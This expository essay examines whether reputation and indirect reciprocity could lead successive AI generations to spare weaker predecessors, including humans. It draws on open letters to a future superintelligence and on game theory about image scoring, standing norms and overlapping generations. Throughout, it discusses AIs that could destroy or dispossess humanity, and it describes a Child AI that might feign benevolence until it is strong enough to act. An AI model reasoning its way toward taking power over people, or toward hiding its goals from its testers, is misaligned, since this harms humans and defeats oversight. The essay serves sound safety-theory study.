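# Can reputation and indirect reciprocity give successive AI generations reasons to protect weaker predecessors?

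## The argument that an AI should spare humans because it too will be overtaken

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because third parties who learn of the help are then more likely to help you. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why people are kind to strangers they will never meet again. A few writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to an AI that could destroy humanity and does not care whether humanity lives.

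These writers point out that something stronger will probably overtake such an AI, leaving it as helpless as humans were before it. If the stronger agent will treat the AI as the AI treated the weak, the AI has a selfish reason to leave humans alone. The strength of that reason depends on whether reputation can work between successive generations of machines as it does among people.

### Where the argument comes from

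In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published an open letter to a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They hoped that the letter would enter the training data of later models, so that an AI would read it before gaining the power to kill anyone. Most of the letter gives other reasons for mercy, such as that the AI might be living in a simulation that tests its character or might one day meet aliens who disapprove of what it did, but one short passage concerns the agents that the AI will itself create. They argue that even an AI with no rivals left may end up building something that can harm it and wants to. In their view, an AI that spares its own creators takes a step towards an equilibrium in which agents do not eliminate their creators, and it then has less to fear from its creations.

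Chakrabarti (2025), a doctoral candidate at Goldsmiths in London, revised the letter, copying some parts and rewriting others. The changes to this passage are small, but they bring it closer to the theory it depends on. In the new wording, an AI that spares humanity helps to create "something like what humans call a 'norm'", which later agents follow so that they too have less to fear. The norm does not hold where an agent has overridingly strong reasons to eliminate its creators. In a new footnote, Chakrabarti refers to Robert Axelrod, Martin Nowak and Robin Hanson on the idea that human norms may result from games played within and between generations. Chakrabarti also warns there that human intuitions about such games come from short lifetimes, short communication distances and minds that are much alike, and "will likely not apply to you, at least without significant modification".

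Both letters borrow heavily from *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), which gives around forty arguments for sparing humans. Turchin writes mainly for what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Several of his arguments concern relations between AI generations. In the most developed of these, the AI has reason to fear its creator, rather than its successors as in the 2023 letter. Turchin expects a self-improving AI, the Parent AI, to test new versions of itself, Child AIs, in simulations. The Parent will probably shut down any Child that fails to show benevolence to its creators, because such a Child might later turn against the Parent. An AI reading the message cannot rule out that it is a Child under test, and it does not know who is running the test, so it has to be benevolent to whatever creators it finds, including weak human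 ones.

Turchin argues for testing an AI on its treatment of the weak because this reveals how it really makes decisions. He compares the AI to the traveller in the Parfit's hitchhiker puzzle. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert who can pay for the rescue only once they reach town, where he could simply run away. In the comparison, the ride corresponds to humans bringing the AI into existence, and the payment corresponds to the AI's benevolence, which humans will be unable to enforce.

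A more recent version of the argument is about property. In *48*, the forty-eighth episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize argues that AIs should have property rights. Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything people own is worth something like a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves, but on Assadi's account they hold back largely because everyone else would realise that they might be next. The same reasoning applies to AIs of three kinds, A (the weakest), B and C (the most capable), with humans below all of them. If the AIs dispossess humans, the A AIs will see that they are next in line.

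Filan was not convinced that they would. The AIs could draw the line between agents that still do useful work and agents that do none, and under that rule the A AIs would be safe. Assadi replied that the A AIs will one day be useless too, while still holding the property they saved, and will then be in the same position as humans. *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi's written version of the argument, describes the fear this way: "Everyone fears that if expropriation becomes normal, he may be next."

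*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, an essay on Robin Hanson's blog, makes a closely related argument. Once a society has preyed on one weak group, its members expect it to do so again, and that expectation makes the first attack seem much more harmful. On this view, robots that gained power gradually and lawfully, and stayed well integrated into society, would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees.

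The 2023 letter's scenario has one dominant AI, whose successors do not exist yet, while Assadi imagines a society of AIs that exist at the same time and decide together whether to permit a seizure.

### Generations, successors and sparing

In this argument, a generation is any AI, or group of AIs, at roughly one level of capability. This is looser than the everyday sense, which is a model or family of models that a developer trains and releases at about the same time, until a more capable one displaces it. A sequence of such agents forms a chain if each is more capable than the one before it and can decide that agent's fate. An agent's predecessor is the one immediately before it in the chain, and its successor is the one immediately after. Humans come first in the chain, and the first AI able to overpower them is their successor.

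Even a very powerful AI may fail to control its successors, including those it builds itself. The open letters give distance as a reason. No signal travels faster than light, so an AI on Earth that sends a copy of itself to the nearest star must wait more than eight years for the answer to any question. In that time the copy and its goals may have changed. The problem can also arise without distance. Turchin's Parent AI wants its Child to keep its goals, but a Child with other goals could behave well until it was strong enough to act on them, so the Parent tests it without telling it. Chakrabarti reminds the AI that it could also be overtaken by an AI it did not build, since it may share the world with others that have different designs and aims, some of them perhaps in hiding.

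Sparing a weaker agent means, at the least, not destroying it. Chakrabarti asks for more. In the revised letter, Chakrabarti pleads with the AI not to "Replace" humans, which a footnote defines as killing or enslaving them, making them suffer materially more than people ordinarily do, or altering the ecological conditions they need to survive. The definition doesn't cover control of the future, so an AI could run the whole accessible universe without Replacing anybody, provided that its rule carried little risk of death, slavery or greatly increased suffering for humans. Chakrabarti concedes that the definition is vague and inconsistent.

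Assadi's proposal goes further by letting humans keep their land and shares and live on the income while AIs do all the work. The strongest form of sparing, then, leaves the weaker agent its resources and the freedom to use them. An argument that justifies the weakest form may not justify this one, because a powerful AI would give up much less by keeping a few thousand humans alive in a reserve than by leaving eight billion people in possession of the Earth.

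### Some terms from game theory

The donation game is the simplest model of help. One player can give up an amount c so that another player gains a larger amount b. Suppose c is 1 and b is 3, and two players each decide whether to help the other. If both help, each ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. If neither helps, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper ends up with −1 and the other player with 3.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, because a driver who switches to the right while everyone else keeps left will crash. In a donation game that two strangers play once, mutual refusal is the only equilibrium, because refusing leaves a player 1 better off than helping, whatever the other player does. Both would prefer that both help, but neither can bring that about by changing only their own choice.

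Repetition can change this. Direct reciprocity is help between two parties who expect to deal with each other again. You look after my children this week and I look after yours the next, and if I fail to turn up, you stop. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein, relies on direct reciprocity. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-player donation game above, and that each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other permanently. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and bring claims in court, the two sides could instead make repeated small trades. As Assadi told Filan, this proposal assumes that AIs still want human labour, for instance to maintain data centres. Direct reciprocity does not protect humans from an AI that wants nothing they can offer.

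In indirect reciprocity, a third party returns the help. Ann helps Bob, who will never be able to return the favour. Carol hears of it and helps Ann when Ann is in trouble. Ann's reputation is what Carol knows or believes about her past conduct, and Ann benefits overall from helping Bob if that reputation brings her enough help from others. It is harder to explain why Carol should help Ann, and there is a large body of theory on the conditions under which such help is stable.

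A norm is a rule that members of a group generally follow, expect one another to follow, and penalize one another for breaking. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherer bands, where luck in hunting varies a great deal and hunters share what they kill. If a good hunter keeps his meat for himself, the others ridicule him, then ostracize him, and typically kill him if he still refuses to share. The norm of sparing the weak, as used here, is the rule that agents do not destroy or dispossess weaker ones even when they can, and that those who break the rule lose its protection.

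In a chain of AIs, c in the donation game is whatever the stronger agent gives up by sparing the weaker one, such as land, energy or freedom from interference. The benefit b is what the weaker agent keeps. An AI that spares humans gets nothing back from them, but hopes to receive b later from its own successor, as Ann does from Carol.

### The argument in six premises

None of the writers above lays the argument out step by step. Put together from their versions, it runs as follows:

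1. An AI in power expects that a stronger agent, which it does not control, will overtake it.
2. The AI cares about surviving that event.
3. The successor can learn how the AI treated agents weaker than itself.
4. The successor will treat the AI accordingly.
5. The successor has its own reason to do so, because it faces the same prospect.
6. Humans count among the weak agents whose treatment matters.

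If all six hold, and the AI would lose less by sparing humans than it would gain from its successor sparing it, then sparing humans is in the AI's own interest.

The expectation in premise 1 must hold for every generation of AI. Filan said Assadi's case assumes, among other things, that progress continues after AIs have made humans obsolete, so that newer AIs keep making older ones obsolete and differ from them in some way that matters. An AI that could upgrade itself forever would not have to worry about becoming obsolete. Assadi responded by asking why humans could not then be upgraded too. He also suggested an alternative to premise 1, in which AIs choose to stop working at some point and live on their savings, but he declined to rely on it.

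"Surviving" in premise 2 can mean that the AI goes on running, that it keeps its property, or only that its goals are carried forward. Turchin claims that most goals give an agent some reason to preserve itself, since an agent that no longer exists cannot advance them.

Premises 3 and 4 connect the AI's conduct now to its fate later. Records, surviving witnesses or other traces must inform the successor of that conduct, and the successor must act on the information. (The open letters also invoke other observers, such as aliens and the owners of a simulation, whose judgement would not depend on there being a successor.) In the numbers used earlier, an AI that spares humans and then receives mercy ends with 2, and one that destroys them and then perishes ends with 0. The argument fails if the AI would receive mercy even after destroying humans, which is worth 3, or perish even after sparing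 them, which is worth −1. Premise 4 is that the successor will tell the two kinds of AI apart and treat them differently.

Premise 5 supplies the successor's motive, without which premise 4 would have little support. In a version of Assadi's example where the AIs arrive one after another, A has spared humans, and B now has A in its power. B owes A nothing and could use what A has. According to the argument, B refrains because C will come later and will look at what B did to A. Each later AI is supposed to have the same reason to refrain, because another will follow it. If A had destroyed humans, the norm would no longer protect A, and B could take what it liked without damaging its own reputation.

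Premise 6 is that successor AIs will not exclude humans from the norm they keep among themselves. It is easy to overlook because the people making the argument are human. C might care a great deal about how B treated A, another AI, and hardly at all about how A treated humans. Filan's distinction between useful and useless agents is one way AIs could exclude humans from such a norm.

### What kind of reason this is

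Philosophers call this kind of reason prudential because it appeals to the agent's own interests, whatever those are. The open letters also contain moral appeals, such as the suggestion that there may be a universal morality the AI has yet to discover, but the argument from successors does not depend on them. Chakrabarti, following the 2023 authors, mostly assumes an AI that neither loves nor hates humans and could put their atoms to other uses. Turchin writes for the paperclip maximiser, a stock example in discussions of AI risk. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would turn people into paperclips without malice. Turchin says that a benevolent AI may not need to read his message, which he presents as a last chance, for use on an AI whose makers have failed to give it good values.

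An AI of this kind will compare costs and benefits. Let V be the value that it places on surviving its successor, let c again be the cost of sparing humans, and let p be the amount by which sparing them raises the chance that the successor spares the AI. Then sparing humans pays if

p × V > c.

Turchin asks the AI to devote one millionth of its resources to benevolence, which for an AI in command of a galaxy would still give humans the energy of about 100,000 stars. If the AI values survival as much as everything it owns, p must then exceed one in a million. Turchin is sure that benevolence improves the AI's chances by more than that, but he bases this on all his arguments combined, many of which concern simulations, and he gives no separate figure for what an AI should expect from its successors. More generous treatment would raise the threshold. If leaving humans their land and property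 took a thousandth of the AI's resources, p would have to exceed one in a thousand.

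## How reputation sustains help between agents who may never meet again

If an AI spares humans, its reward has to come from a successor that gained nothing from that choice. The biologist Richard Alexander called this kind of exchange indirect reciprocity and argued that human moral systems grew out of it. Since the late 1990s, mathematicians and biologists have worked out when it benefits the agents who practice it. Their standard models assume that everyone who knows an agent's record judges it the same way, though real observers make mistakes and disagree.

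### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which randomly chosen pairs play a donation game, where only one player, the donor, can help the other, the recipient. Every player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps as a donor, and falls by one when the player refuses. Receiving help doesn't change the score. Each player's strategy is to help anyone whose score is at least some threshold k, so a player with a very low k helps everybody and one with a very high k helps nobody.

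In Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation, b was ten times c, and each of 100 players had two or three turns per generation, so the same two players hardly ever met again. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The simulation began with a random mixture of strategies, and after 166 generations only one was left, which was to help anyone whose score was zero or higher. When they instead simulated strategies that depended only on the player's own score, not the recipient's, players helped in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. For help to last, donors who want a good name must also treat recipients differently according to their records, as premise 4 requires of a successor.

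A simpler version of the model shows how much information this takes. A player's image is now either good or bad, and depends only on what the player did the last time it was a donor. Players are either defectors, who never help, or discriminators, who help unless they know the recipient's image is bad. A discriminator knows a given recipient's image with probability q.

Suppose that everyone except Ann discriminates, and that Ann is deciding whether to help Bob, whose image is good. Helping costs her c. It makes a difference to her only later, when she is the recipient and Carol is the donor. If Carol does not know what Ann did, Carol helps her anyway. If Carol does know, which happens with probability q, Ann gets b if she helped Bob and nothing if she refused. Each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so on average Ann will be a recipient once before her next turn as donor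 overwrites her record. Helping Bob therefore pays if

qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be greater than one third. If Carol has an even chance of knowing Ann's record, Ann should help, because she gives up 1 to gain 1.5 on average. She should refuse if the chance is only one in four, since her average gain would then be 0.75.

Nowak and Sigmund point out that this condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if their relatedness is greater than c/b. Here q, the chance of knowing someone's record, replaces relatedness. The condition also has the same form as p × V > c in the argument from successors. V corresponds to b, and p, the amount by which sparing the weak raises an AI's chance of being spared, equals q if every successor discriminates.

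The calculation assumes that the game goes on long enough for Ann to get her turn as recipient. If it may stop after any round, Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must also exceed

(bq + c)/(bq − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, that is two rounds if everyone's record is known, five if q is one half, and eleven if q is 0.4. The number grows without limit as q falls towards one third.

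Records are harder to know in larger groups. In another simulation, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act. Over the long run, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. When b is ten times c, the threshold for q is one in ten, roughly the share of a group of 100 that sees any one act.

### Why image scoring fails

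Under image scoring, if Ann refuses to help a cheat, she saves c, but observers record only that she refused, and her own image turns bad. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image under this rule as contagious. Carol refuses Ann, Carol's image turns bad too, and the bad image keeps spreading through people who never cheated anyone.

A self-interested player would not start the contagion. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2 again, Ann gives up 1 by helping the cheat and earns a good image worth 1.5, exactly as she did by helping Bob. So whenever qb > c, Ann does best to help everybody, including cheats. But if everybody does that, players with a bad image get as much help as anyone else, and a player does better by cheating.

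This is the second-order free-rider problem. An ordinary free rider takes help and gives none. A second-order free rider gives help but leaves discriminators to refuse cheats and lose reputation for doing so, so it benefits from the discipline they impose without bearing that loss.

Image scoring is fragile even when no defectors remain. Discriminators and unconditional helpers then behave identically and do equally well, so the share of unconditional helpers can drift upwards by chance. Let x be the share of discriminators. Ann's record matters only if the next donor is a discriminator who knows it, so in a long game helping leaves her better off only if xqb > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2, defectors can invade once discriminators make up less than two thirds of the population. Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations repeatedly went through a cycle in which discriminators replaced defectors,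 unconditional helpers slowly replaced discriminators, and then defectors returned.

This failure is serious for the argument about AI. Suppose that B's reputation improves whenever it spares a predecessor, no matter what the predecessor did. If B gains more from that reputation than it loses by sparing A, it will spare A even if A wiped out humanity. A can foresee this. With the numbers used for the six premises, A gets 3 by destroying humans and being spared, and only 2 by sparing them. Premise 4 fails because successors won't punish any predecessor if they gain more from a reputation for mercy.

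Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, avoided the problem by letting donors choose whom in their group to help. Donors could pass over cheats and help someone better, and cooperation was almost complete. An AI that has just overtaken another cannot choose a worthier predecessor to help.

### Standing and the leading eight

The more general solution is to judge a refusal by who was refused. The economist Robert Sugden proposed such a rule in the 1980s. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that in his model, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Failing to help someone who is not in good standing doesn't change an agent's standing.

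Ann now does better by refusing to help a cheat. She keeps her 1 and her good standing, whereas if she helped she would lose 1 and gain nothing, because her standing was already good. Unconditional helpers therefore fall behind whenever there are cheats to refuse.

*Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) gives a short history of the dispute between image scoring and standing. Leimar and Hammerstein showed in 2001 that standing supports cooperation much better than image scoring in a population with a more complex structure. Panchanathan and Boyd then allowed for errors, such as a player failing to help when it meant to, and found that standing can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that rival strategies cannot invade it, but image scoring is not. A few errors can even help a standing rule, because there is then always somebody in bad standing, and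 unconditional helpers keep losing out by helping them.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every norm based on up to three factors, namely what the donor did, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation. Each factor has two possible values, so there are eight possible situations. A norm labels the donor good or bad in each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 norms. A donor's strategy specifies whether to help for each of the four combinations of the two reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Of the 4,096 pairs of norm and strategy, eight maintain a high level of cooperation and resist every rival strategy. Researchers call them the leading eight and number them L1 to L8.

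*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) sets out all eight. When the donor has a good reputation, the eight reduce to two patterns, shown here beside image scoring.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
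| L1, L3 (simple standing), L4, L7 | good | bad | good | good |
| L2, L5, L6 (stern judging), L8 | good | bad | bad | good |

Under all eight norms, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, whereas under image scoring the refusal damages the donor's reputation. A good donor can also help a bad recipient and stay good under L1, L3, L4 and L7, but becomes bad by doing so under L2, L5, L6 and L8, which makes refusal a duty. In the strategy that belongs to each of the eight norms, a good donor refuses a bad recipient.

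Stern judging is the simplest of the norms that require refusal. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that it emerged when they simulated natural selection acting on whole groups as well as on individuals. They attribute its success partly to its lack of ambiguity and partly to its prompt forgiveness, which offsets its unrelenting punishment. All eight norms include forgiveness, since a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again. The norms differ in how they judge one bad agent's treatment of another.

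Ohtsuki and Iwasa had compared strategies only among players who agreed about what counts as good. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, also included rivals with different moral judgements, and the leading eight resisted them too. They then added players who sometimes cheat secretly. Whether an honest population can keep these cheats out depends on a rule like qb > c, where q is the chance that the cheating is discovered.

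Such norms give B the selfish reason that premise 5 requires, because B loses its good standing if it dispossesses an A that spared humans, but not if it dispossesses an A that destroyed them.

The strength of that reason depends on which norm the AIs follow. Under simple standing, B gains only c by refusing to spare a guilty A. Turchin's case for mercy relies on c being tiny, perhaps a millionth of an AI's resources. With so little to gain, B would spare A if it had even a slight preference for keeping A around, out of curiosity for instance. A threat that B will probably not carry out gives A little reason to behave. Under stern judging, the threat is more credible because C would hold it against B if B spared a guilty A. The smaller c is, the more the argument needs a norm against sparing the guilty.

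In Assadi's version, several AIs decide together whether to permit a seizure, so the pairwise models fit it less well. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups whose members contribute to a common pool and share the proceeds equally, so no one can withhold help from a bad member without also withholding it from the rest. For groups of three, they identified 128 successful norms that share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt", under which a good member stops contributing if even one other member is a known cheat. For pairs, the same principle gives the leading eight.

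Wei and colleagues also note that never helping is stable under any norm. If nobody else helps, a lone discriminator gains nothing by earning a good reputation. The theory shows that a norm of helping can last once most agents follow it, but not whether agents without such a norm would ever adopt one.

### When help comes in degrees

In the models described so far, a donor either helps or refuses, but an AI can spare humans more or less generously. Lee and colleagues let both help and reputation take any value between 0 and 1, and asked whether a population that starts out fully cooperative would resist a player who gives slightly less than everyone else.

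For norms like the leading eight, cooperation holds if the product of two sensitivities is greater than c/b. The first is how far a donor's reputation falls when the donor gives a little less, and the second is how much other players cut their help when a reputation falls. The probability q does not affect this condition, because Lee and colleagues count payoffs in the long run, after opinions have adjusted to conduct. An AI that one successor judges only once would not benefit from that adjustment.

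If b = 3 and c = 1, the product of the two sensitivities must be greater than one third. Suppose that a donor who gives 10% less loses only 2% of its reputation, and that others cut their help to it by the same 2%. The sensitivities are then 0.2 and 1, so their product is only 0.2 and the donor gains by giving less. By the same reasoning, if a successor thought almost as well of an AI that kept a few thousand humans in a reserve as of one that left humanity its land and property, the AI would have too little reputational reason to choose the more generous course. A norm against exterminating humans could therefore be stable even as a norm against taking their land and property weakened.

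### Rewarding the helpful and passing help on

The argument works only if C spares B because of how B treated A. Biologists call this downstream reciprocity, in which an agent with a record of helping is more likely to receive help. In upstream reciprocity, an agent that has received help then helps a third party, perhaps out of gratitude, without asking whether that party deserves it.

In *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, Dubey and Chakraborty (June 2026) compare two kinds of reciprocity. In their model, upstream reciprocators help if the last donor they met helped them, downstream reciprocators help recipients with a good image, and defectors never help. When only upstream reciprocators and defectors are present, the defectors take over almost completely. Upstream reciprocators give to whoever comes next, so defectors receive as much help as upstream reciprocators do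 but give none. However large the benefit b of being helped, upstream reciprocators are always behind by what they give up to help.

Upstream reciprocators, who pass help on, can survive only if the population also includes downstream reciprocators, who check others' records before helping. Downstream reciprocators protect them by refusing to help defectors and by helping upstream reciprocators who have a good image. In Dubey and Chakraborty's equations, all three types can then persist together, or downstream reciprocators can come to dominate, depending on how many agents are in a grateful state and how many have a good image.

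The order of events in a chain also rules out upstream reciprocity. B has to decide what to do with A before C arrives and decides what to do with B, so nobody stronger has yet shown B mercy that it could pass on. B could be grateful to whoever built it, but repaying its makers is direct reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund mention an older model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which help passes around a ring back to the first giver. Cooperation was unlikely in that model unless the ring was small, closed and long-lasting, and a chain of AIs is not closed.

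Modellers usually erase every reputation when a new generation begins, as Nowak and Sigmund did, and most do so without comment. Dubey and Chakraborty also ran a version of their simulations in which they replaced only some of the players at a time and let the survivors keep their records. The choice between erasing all records and keeping the survivors' could determine whether the two kinds of reciprocator coexisted or the downstream kind dominated alone. A chain of AIs needs the version in which survivors keep their records, because B would have nothing to judge A by if A's record disappeared when B took over.

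### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Most of this theory is about evolution, in which successful strategies spread because the players who use them leave more offspring or attract imitators. That process doesn't describe how an AI would decide whether to spare humans. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines when agents that care only about their own rewards will learn to cooperate from experience.

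The agents use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of helping and of refusing in every situation it can face. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, occasionally tries one at random, and updates its estimates using the rewards that follow. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward at the next step counts compared with one now. When γ is 0, only immediate rewards count, and when it is close to 1, future rewards count almost as much.

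Under image scoring, Geng and colleagues proved that discriminating is stable if

γq > c/b.

Discounting the future adds one factor, γ, to Ann's calculation. She gives up c now, and her good image brings her b with probability q one step later, so the expected benefit is worth γqb to her now. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2, helping is worthwhile only if γ is greater than two thirds. Impatience and others' ignorance of her record reduce the expected benefit in the same way, so an agent that cares more about the future can have reason to help even when others are less likely to know its record.

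They tested the condition on a population of 100 agents with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. The agents began by refusing everyone and ended up as discriminators. Refusing everyone is also stable in this game, but each agent learned from a small random sample of encounters, and chance variation in those samples moved the population away from it.

Geng and colleagues made these agents refuse every recipient with a bad image, so the agents learned only whether to help recipients with a good one. Given the choice, they would have run into the second-order free-rider problem, because helping a bad recipient improves an agent's image as much as helping a good one. Agents needed no such restriction to learn the leading eight strategies. When agents can see practically every reputation, all eight strategies are stable under their own norms if γ > c/b, and in simulations agents that began by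 refusing everyone could learn each of them.

A real AI could not learn about its successor by trial and error, because it would not survive to use what it learned. But the condition does not depend on learning this way. It compares the long-run value of helping with that of refusing when everyone else discriminates, and an AI capable of planning could make that comparison in advance. The AI would have to know that its successors will discriminate, which the agents in the simulation learned about one another by meeting many times.

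### Taking turns as giver and receiver

Every one of these results depends on donors becoming recipients. Nowak and Sigmund give each player an equal chance of either role in every round, and so do Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta. In Geng and colleagues' model both members of a pair give and receive in the same encounter. Ann's reason to help Bob was that she would soon be in Bob's position. If the chance of that is only r, her condition becomes

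rqb > c,

and with b = 3, c = 1 and every record known, r must be greater than one third. An agent certain never to need help has r = 0, and no reputation, however good, would repay it for helping anyone.

The order of the two roles also matters. Nowak and Sigmund observe that if each player has only two turns in its life, a defector has just one chance in four of facing punishment, because it can be punished only if it is a donor first and a recipient afterwards. An AI that takes power and is later overtaken goes through the roles in that order, which fits the argument. But once the first AI has overtaken humans, they can receive mercy but can never again grant or refuse it, and none of these models includes a player like that.

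## When a chain of ever stronger agents can keep the norm

An AI in a chain can grant mercy only once, before it needs mercy itself. Economists have long studied a similar problem in pensions. People of working age support the old, who can do nothing for them in return, and count on the next generation to do the same for them.

### Why selfish people might support the old

In *Charity*, Hammond (1975) asked whether charity is altruism or "cooperative egoism". In *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, Kim and Morooka (2024) cite that essay and a 1986 paper by Jacques Cremer as studies of cooperation in organisations that outlast their members. Economists model such cases as overlapping-generations games, which go on indefinitely while each player takes part for a limited time and is then replaced.

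*Intergenerational Political Economy* (Shubik, 1980) gives a small example in which people live for three periods, childhood, middle age and old age. Only the middle-aged have food. Each has three units, which will not keep, to divide between a child, an old parent and themselves. The value of a meal is the square root of the amount eaten. If everyone shares equally, each person eats one unit per period and gets a lifetime value of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the middle-aged keep all their food, each person gets √3, or about 1.73.

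Equal sharing is not an equilibrium if people ignore the past, a case Shubik heads "Not Enough Glue". A selfish person then feeds nobody, because their child will treat them the same in old age whether or not they fed anyone.

Shubik then let people take history into account. Each middle-aged person feeds their child and parent if that parent did the same in middle age, and otherwise feeds neither. Someone who keeps all three units now goes hungry in old age, for a lifetime total of 1 + 1.73 + 0 = 2.73. That is less than the 3 from equal sharing, so equal sharing is an equilibrium even though everyone is selfish. An AI that spares its predecessor so that its successor will spare it follows the same logic.

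But Shubik's rule has the same flaw that undermines image scoring. Suppose your parent broke the rule. If you keep everything, as the rule requires, your child will see that you fed nobody and let you starve, so you get only 1.73 from middle age onwards. If you share equally instead, your child will support you and you get 2. You would therefore forgive your parent, who can foresee this and so has no punishment to fear.

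Cigno (2005), in *The Political Economy of Intergenerational Cooperation*, describes a "family constitution" that avoids the problem. It sets a minimum that each adult must pay to each child and to a parent, but adults owe nothing to a parent who broke the rules. An adult with such a parent can keep the money and still expect support from her own children, so she gains by punishing and the threat is credible. This is a standing norm applied to a line of descent. Cigno also points out that only adults can punish other adults, since children and the old lack the means. Similarly, only the agent currently in power in a chain can enforce anything.

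Cigno compares paying one's parent to paying an entrance fee that entitles an adult to support later. In the argument from successors, the first AI's equivalent of this fee is leaving humans alone. Many different fees can be self-enforcing in Cigno's model. By analogy, a chain of AIs could settle on a norm of leaving predecessors their property, or on one that only keeps them alive.

### What Kandori's theorem requires

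Shubik's and Cigno's examples are special cases. Kandori (1992) proved a general result, a folk theorem, in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*. Folk theorems show that players who interact for long enough can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. Kandori showed that players with limited lives can come close to any such outcome if they live long enough and overlap with one another for long enough.

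Players about to retire have little to lose, so the agreement can allow them to be selfish in their last few rounds. Anyone who is selfish earlier loses the others' cooperation for the rest of their career. Punishing an offender may leave the others worse off at the time, but they can collect a reward for it after the offender has gone.

Kim and Morooka define an overlap as a stretch of rounds in which no player enters or leaves. With three players and overlaps of ten rounds, each player stays for thirty rounds and one of the three retires every ten rounds. Kandori assumed that players care as much about later rounds as about earlier ones, but noted that the result also holds for players who are merely very patient. Kim and Morooka report a later theorem by Morooka in which the players' patience is fixed first and the overlap is then made long enough for that level of patience.

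A chain of AIs may lack the long overlap that the theorem requires, which is measured in rounds of interaction rather than years. If B overtakes A suddenly and completely, A can no longer reward or punish B, however long A was in power before. The theorem fits Assadi's society better, because AIs of several generations coexist there and interact repeatedly.

A long reign may even weaken an AI's incentive to spare humans if its successor will judge it only once, because the reward comes later. If the AI discounts the future by 1% a year, its successor's mercy, worth 100 to it when it loses power, is worth only about 1.8 to it 400 years earlier.

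A sudden takeover is closer to Shubik's and Cigno's models of families, where each generation decides once and then depends on the next. Cooperation in these models doesn't require a long overlap between generations, but it does require an endless line of descendants and good knowledge of the past. Folk theorems also show only that cooperation is possible. Everyone acting selfishly is still an equilibrium, and the participants in *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) failed to exploit the structure of the game.

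### A simple model of the chain

This illustrative model does not come from the literature. An AI in power loses c if it spares its predecessor. With probability p, a stronger successor that the AI does not control will overtake it, and being spared by that successor would be worth b to the AI. The successor knows the AI's record with probability q. It destroys the AI if it knows the AI broke the norm, and otherwise spares it.

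An AI that spares its predecessor can expect pb − c. One that destroys its predecessor survives only if the successor does not find out, so it can expect p(1 − q)b. Sparing is better if

pqb > c.

The condition is the same if the successor is more suspicious and destroys every AI whose record it does not know, because sparing is then worth pqb − c and destroying is worth nothing.

This is the earlier condition rqb > c, with p as the chance of ever being in the recipient's position. (In the inequality p × V > c, p stood for the whole amount by which sparing humans raises the AI's chance of survival. Here that amount is p × q.)

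Let c = 1, b = 100 and q = 0.5. If the AI has an even chance of meeting a successor it does not control, p = 0.5 and pqb = 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, which is far more than the cost of 1. If p is 0.01, pqb is 0.5, and the AI does better by destroying its predecessor. It breaks even at p = 0.02. With these numbers a chance of one in thirty is enough, so premise 1 does not require an AI to think that something will probably overtake it.

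The model assumes that the successor will enforce the norm. Under premise 5, the successor enforces it because it has to make the same calculation about its own successor.

### Unravelling from the last agent

Suppose the chain runs from humans through A and B to C, and everyone knows that nothing will ever overtake C. A selfish C has no reason to spare B, whatever B did. B therefore gains nothing by sparing A and destroys it. A can foresee this, so it gains nothing by sparing humans. A longer chain would not help. If everyone knows that the thousandth AI will be the last, the 999th has no reason to spare the 998th, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, back to the first.

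Game theorists call a similar puzzle the chainstore paradox. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain of shops that faces possible competitors in 20 markets, one after another. The chain's only reason to fight a competitor is to scare off later ones, so it won't fight in the last market. The nineteenth competitor can therefore work out that a fight in its own market wouldn't scare off the twentieth, and every earlier competitor can reason the same way.

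Shubik faced the same problem when designing a three-round version of the family game for people to play. The last active player would grow old after the experiment ended. To give that player a reason to share, Shubik had to specify in advance how the next generation would behave.

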